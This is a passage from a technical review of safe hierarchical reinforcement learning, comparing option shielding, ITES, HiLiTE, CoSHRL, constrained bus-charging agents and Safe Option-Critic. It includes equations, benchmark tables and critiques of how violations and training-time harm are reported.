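### Making unsafe subtasks less likely

The agent uses the scores to adjust its high-level policy Π:

Π⁺(o | s) = q(s, o) · Π(o | s) / Σ q(s, o′) · Π(o′ | s),

where the sum covers all the subtasks available in s. This is the rule that Jamgochian and colleagues used in *SHAIL*, with a learned score in place of a prediction from constant velocity.

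A subtask with a score of zero never runs, but a low score above zero only makes a subtask less likely. Suppose the policy chooses a shortcut 98% of the time and each of two detours 1% of the time. If the shortcut scores 0.05 and the detours score 0.99 and 0.95, the agent still takes the shortcut 72% of the time after the adjustment. To make the shortcut rare, training would also have to lower the policy's own probability of choosing it, for example by withholding the reward after a violation. If every available subtask scores zero, the formula divides by zero and the agent needs another rule.

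### School-time pedestrians in LogiCity

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulator of simplified city streets on a grid. The agent must travel from a fixed start to a fixed goal, and it sees only its coordinates and whether it is school time. It is school time in half of the episodes, chosen at random, and pedestrians are then on the shortest route. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, commits a violation or reaches a step limit. In each of the four subtasks, the agent walks to the next junction in one compass direction.

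There are two maps. The large one has 43 × 43 cells, eight pedestrians and a military zone that is always off limits, so the safe route at school time is a long detour. The "stochastic" one has 23 × 23 cells and three pedestrians, but at each step there is a 30% chance that the agent repeats its previous move whatever it chooses. It can therefore run into a pedestrian even when it chooses to turn away.

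All the agents used the same learning algorithm for 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over ten training runs. The five baselines were:

- an agent that chooses single moves, with no safety measure;
- the same agent with a shield that looks one step ahead;
- an agent that chooses subtasks, with no safety measure;
- the same agent with a penalty for each violation;
- the same agent with a limit on expected cost.

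| Map | Baseline | Fewer violations with pretrained critic | Fewer violations with online critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Subtasks, no safety measure | Close to 100% | 87% |
| Large | Subtasks, cost limit | Close to 100% | 83% |
| Stochastic | Subtasks, cost limit | 99% | 80% |
| Stochastic | Subtasks, penalty | 99% | 79% |
| Stochastic | Single moves, one-step shield | 98% | 75% |

On the large map, the other three baselines had few violations but did not learn to solve the task. On the stochastic map, every agent learned a nearly optimal route.

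The percentages don't show how many violations remain. In tuning runs on the large map, the agent with the cost limit made about 773 violations, so a cut of 83% would leave the online critic with about 130. The agent with penalties made only 139 in its own tuning runs, but it never reached the goal. The two therefore had roughly the same number of violations, and the online critic's advantage is that it solves the task.

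Ascari and colleagues do not report how many violations the agent made while pretraining its critic, so the near-zero figures may leave out most of them. Violations during pretraining are acceptable in a simulator but would not be on a street.

The critic also had an advantage over some baselines, because its rules were correct and its sensors had no noise. The agents with penalties or a cost limit had to learn what was unsafe from violations. The one-step shield is the fairest comparison because it used the same rules as the critic, and the online critic still had 75% fewer violations than the shield. Part of that reduction could come from choosing subtasks instead of single moves, because no baseline combined subtasks with a one-step shield.

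The critic cannot represent a small problem with switching subtasks on the stochastic map. When the agent starts a new subtask, it may repeat the last move of the old one. The safety of the new subtask therefore depends on the direction the agent came from, but the agent's observations don't include that direction. The learned score for a junction is an average over the directions from which the agent arrived during training.

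### Counting what happens after a subtask ends

The score leaves out everything that happens after a subtask terminates, so subtask c in the earlier six-state example scores a perfect 1 even though it leads to state 4. A lane change that touches nothing but ends 15 metres behind a slow lorry would also score 1. LogiCity is unlikely to reveal this weakness, because an agent at a junction can usually go back the way it came.

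A designer could repair the equation by multiplying in the safety of whatever follows:

q⁺(s, o) = E[ p(s, a) · ( β(s′) · V(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · q⁺(s′, o) ) ],

V(s) = the highest q⁺(s, o) among the subtasks available in s.

V is 1 where the task is complete and 0 where the agent has no subtask to run. The only change to the original equation is that V(s′) multiplies β(s′).

Suppose, as before, that a ends in state 3 one time in ten and that d hits the hazard one time in ten. The two equations then give these scores:

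| Subtask | Starts in | Score for the subtask alone | Score including what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| e | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| d | 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The states where V = 1 are 1, 2 and P, which is the safe starting set that pruning found with e available.

The new equation is harder to solve because limiting the length of each subtask no longer guarantees a single solution. The agent can still run short subtasks forever. Waiting in P, for example, gives V(P) = V(P), which any value satisfies, as with the parked car. The calculation therefore has to start with a guess of 1 for every state and work downwards, just as pruning starts with the full set of states.

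In a task with no end, a small risk in every subtask would also push all the scores towards zero, so they would no longer help the agent choose. Counting only the next ten subtasks, say, would avoid this.

Taking the highest score tends to overestimate safety when the scores are noisy estimates. If five subtasks are each 90% safe and the critic is off by a few percentage points on each, the highest estimate will probably be above 90%. The formula also assumes that the agent will pick the safest subtask next time, although it actually chooses subtasks for reward as well as safety. Averaging the scores under the agent's actual policy would remove this assumption, but the critic would then have to relearn its scores whenever the policy changed.

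An agent can also predict safety over a time horizon that ignores the boundaries between subtasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a critic to evaluate single actions by predicting whether the system will stay safe for the next H steps. A filter then changes each action only as much as needed for the critic to predict safety. In a hierarchical agent, this prediction would extend past the end of a subtask whenever fewer than H steps remained, but it would still miss dangers beyond the horizon.

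### Safe subgoals that the agent cannot reach

The upper level of agents like HIRO picks subgoals, so there is no fixed list of subtasks to score. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) presents ITES, an agent of this kind that learns to be safe at both levels.

At the upper level, a neural network called the cost model estimates the probability that a proposed subgoal is safe. It learns from equal numbers of safe and unsafe states that the agent has visited, so that unsafe states influence it even when they are rare. The upper level then learns to prefer subgoals that are reachable, likely to be safe and expected to yield reward.

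Gorbov and colleagues found that this was not enough, because the upper level could learn to choose subgoals that were safe in themselves but that the lower level could not reach, such as a point behind an obstacle. They therefore added a cost critic, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines as an estimate of the expected discounted sum of future costs. Because this estimate covers the rest of the episode, a subgoal that leads to trouble later gets a higher estimated cost even if the place itself is safe.

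The lower level can still break a constraint on the way to a good subgoal, for example by going too fast. To discourage this, ITES also learns a world model, a group of eight neural networks that predict the next state. During training, ITES uses the world model to predict the lower level's next few steps, and the cost model evaluates one predicted state, chosen at random. Gorbov and colleagues also tried summing the cost over all the predicted steps, but training became less stable and the agent less safe.

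Judging only one random state on the imagined path rewards average safety along that path. If one of 19 imagined steps is certain to cause a collision and the rest are completely safe, the average is still about 95%. The imagined steps also affect only training. Although the paper describes checking actions in imagination before carrying them out, the published algorithm carries out each action without this check.

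The main tests used a simulated four-legged robot in two mazes and a robot arm that pushes an object to a target. Each step with the robot too close to a wall, or with the object in a danger zone, has a cost of 1. The table compares ITES with the single-level agent that succeeded most often on each task.

| Task | Cost limit | ITES: success | ITES: cost | Best single-level agent: success | Best single-level agent: cost |
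|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 38% | 83.6 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 5% | 154 |
| Pushing | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 5% | 54.7 |

Several other single-level agents had a lower cost in the C-shaped maze, mainly because they stood still. Hierarchical agents are a better comparison. In the same maze, ITES reached the goal about as often as they did and cut the cost by 42%.

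An agent can meet these limits and still spend much of its time in danger. In the W-shaped maze, ITES spent an average of 183 steps per episode too close to a wall, out of at most 500. According to the paper, ITES meets its limit consistently across training runs, but its cost in the C-shaped maze was 15.2 ± 17.3. If 17.3 is a standard deviation, at least one of the five runs must have exceeded the limit, because five costs between 0 and 25 with that average cannot vary so much.

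Both levels helped keep the robot safe. Without the lower level's imagined steps, the cost varied more, because the robot sometimes broke the constraint on its way to a safe subgoal. The safety weights needed tuning by hand. The upper level's weight was 80 times larger for the mazes and the arm than for simpler navigation tasks, and the lower level's was 6,000 times larger.

### Where to put a cost limit

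If the whole task has a cost limit, a hierarchical agent has to decide which level is responsible for it. Suppose the limit is 30 and the route has three legs, each with a limit of 10. If the only way through the second leg costs 25 and the others cost nothing, the agent would reject a route that meets the overall limit.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems* (Pankayaraj and Varakantham, 2023) gives two more reasons not to split the cost limit among subgoals. The upper level would have to choose a cost along with each subgoal, which makes the number of possible choices infinite. Also, a lower level rewarded for getting closer to its subgoal may stop short of it to stay within its share of the limit.

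Their system, HiLiTE, keeps the limit at the upper level. The lower level has no limit and simply tries to reach each subgoal at low cost. The upper level requires, at each state s,

(expected cost so far) + (expected cost from now on) − (cost counted in both) ≤ C.

If the limit is 30, and the agent spends 12 on average before reaching s and expects to spend another 15 afterwards, it may continue. But the 12 is an average over all the ways of reaching s, so an agent that has already spent 25 on this run may also continue, even though it can expect to finish at 40.

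Pankayaraj and Varakantham prove that a two-level agent can estimate the cost so far from ordinary forward experience. They use this result to extend an earlier safety guarantee for single-level agents to two levels. The proof assumes that every lower-level run ends and that the distribution of the lower level's starting states stays the same. The guarantee also requires correct cost estimates, and it covers only expected cost, so individual runs may exceed the limit.

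One test of HiLiTE adapts the four-room grid from *Safe Option-Critic* by adding pits that each count 10 toward a safety limit. The limit was 30, which still allows an average of three pits per episode. HiLiTE met it and earned as much reward as a hierarchical agent with no limit, while two single-level methods exceeded the limit. On another grid, where picking up a key first raises the reward from 1,000 to 5,000, the single-level methods met the limits of 60 and 90 but earned much less.

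Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023), in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, also enforce the limit only at the upper level, but their upper level is a search algorithm. The lower level learns to travel between nearby points by the shortest path, ignoring cost. It also learns the probability distribution of each trip's cost. The search grows a tree of waypoints from the start and adds a branch only if the path's total cost stays within the limit. Because only the search uses the limit, a user can change it without retraining the agent.

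This system, CoSHRL, can limit the average cost of the worst tenth of runs as well as the overall average. Lu and colleagues prove that every path the search returns meets the limit, and that the search approaches the best such path as it samples more points. The proof covers only the search and takes the learned costs as given. In practice, the lower level must also reach each waypoint reliably.

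CoSHRL calculates the distribution of the total cost as if the costs of the legs were independent. Suppose each of two legs has a 10% chance of costing 10 and otherwise costs nothing. If the costs are independent, the worst tenth of runs costs 11 on average, which meets a limit of 12. If a wet floor causes both costs, so that they always occur together, the worst tenth costs 20, which exceeds the limit. The state in which one leg ends can also link the costs, for example if the robot arrives at a waypoint too fast and skids on the next leg.

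In a maze where each step in a hazard costs 1, CoSHRL reached the goal almost every time. It exceeded limits of 4, 7 and 10 in 4%, 6% and 6% of runs. When the cost of each step was random, Lu and colleagues set a limit of 10 and varied how cautious the search was:

| What the search limits to 10 | Average cost of that group | Runs that cost more than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the worst 90% of runs | 8.5 | 16% |
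| Average of the worst 50% | 9.2 | 11% |
| Average of the worst 10% | 12.1 | 7% |
| No limit (an earlier method) | – | 30.5% |

The most cautious setting had the fewest costly runs but missed its own target. Lu and colleagues attribute the miss to approximations in the learned distributions. In a test with camera images, they set the limit to zero, so any step in a hazard was a violation. The agent exceeded this limit in 2% of runs.

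The full limit can also apply to both levels. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses an upper level to assign buses to chargers and a lower level to set the charging power. Both levels have the same limit on the risk of flat batteries, but each has its own Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while that risk is above the limit and falls while it is below.

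The agent learns when to end a charging assignment by using the cost estimate, which covers the rest of the day. Its decision to unplug a bus therefore accounts for what may happen to that bus afterwards, which the score in Probabilistic Option Shielding leaves out.

In tests on a year of data the agent had not trained on, batteries ran too low on 0.8% of simulated days with six buses and 1.1% with twenty. For a similar agent with a fixed penalty, the rates were 8.9% and 13.0%, respectively. The 0.8% is an average over three runs of 500 days each. Two runs had no violations, so the third had about 12. Qi and colleagues also prove that solving the problem with multipliers comes close to solving the original one if the neural networks can represent good enough policies. The proof does not show that training will find such a policy, or that no bus will run out of charge.

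A simpler approach uses subgoals only in training. In *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals*, Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2024) train one policy under one cost limit and use subgoals to help it learn to reach distant goals. The trained policy then runs without subgoals, so there are no handovers between subtasks. It collided in about 3% of runs on average across several simulated robots.

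### Low variance as an early stand-in for safety

*Safe Option-Critic* (2018, with a journal version in 2021) was an early attempt to learn subtasks and safety together. Jain and colleagues started from option-critic, which learns the subtasks' policies and termination conditions from reward alone, and added a penalty for surprise. They measured surprise by squaring the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the value the agent predicts and the value it observes one step later.

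The rewards on the "unsafe" cells described earlier vary between −15 and 15, so stepping onto one adds about 75 to the squared error on average, however well the agent knows the cell. The agent therefore learns to go around these cells. But if a cell always gave −15, the agent would soon learn to predict this, the penalty for surprise would vanish, and only the ordinary reward would keep the agent away.

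The method also does not account for the safety of handovers between subtasks. Jain and colleagues assume that each subtask handles its own safety, so the penalty drops out of the part of the learning rule that trains termination. A subtask therefore learns to stop wherever switching to another gives a higher expected reward. They also let every subtask start in any state, and suggest restricted initiation sets as future work.

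The Atari tests measured game scores, not harm. With a suitable penalty, the average score rose from 2,285 to 2,711 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 16,881 to 17,642 in Q\*bert. With a larger penalty, the Q\*bert score fell to 298. The 2021 version, by Jain and colleagues, describes safe behaviour as avoiding regions where the outcomes of actions are highly uncertain, which is a more accurate description of what the method does.

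### What has to go wrong during training

An agent that learns from costs or violations has to incur some first. A Lagrange multiplier, for example, rises only when the estimated cost is already over the limit. Qi and colleagues accept this because their agent trains in a simulator. Methods differ in how much harm the agent must cause in order to learn, and in whether the published results include that harm.

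| Method | What the agent has to experience | Do the main results count harm during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic Option Shielding | Steps that the rules mark as unsafe | Yes for the online critic; not reported for pretraining |
| ITES | Time in danger zones, starting with 30,000 random steps | No, the final costs come from tests after training |
| HiLiTE | Visits to pits | Yes, as curves over training |
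| CoSHRL | Trips through hazards, since the lower level ignores cost | No |
| Bus charging | Simulated batteries running too low | No |
| Safe Option-Critic | Repeated visits to cells with random rewards | Partly, as returns but not as harm |

After ITES's 30,000 initial random steps, its cost model identified only 20–30% of the hazardous states in the C-shaped maze. The model needed about 500,000 steps to become competent, and in the meantime the upper level used it to choose subgoals even though it missed most of the hazardous states.

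Probabilistic Option Shielding could in principle cause much less harm during learning. If the rules give an action a safety of zero, the critic's target is zero whatever happens next, so the agent could record that target without taking the action. The published method, however, learns only from steps the agent has taken. A version that skipped these actions would still need rules that cover every danger and sensors that detect each danger in time.

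Rare dangers are the hardest to learn. If a lane change ends badly once in a thousand runs, the agent needs about 3,000 lane changes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad outcome. Until it sees one, a critic that learns only from outcomes has no data that would lower its score for that lane change below 1.
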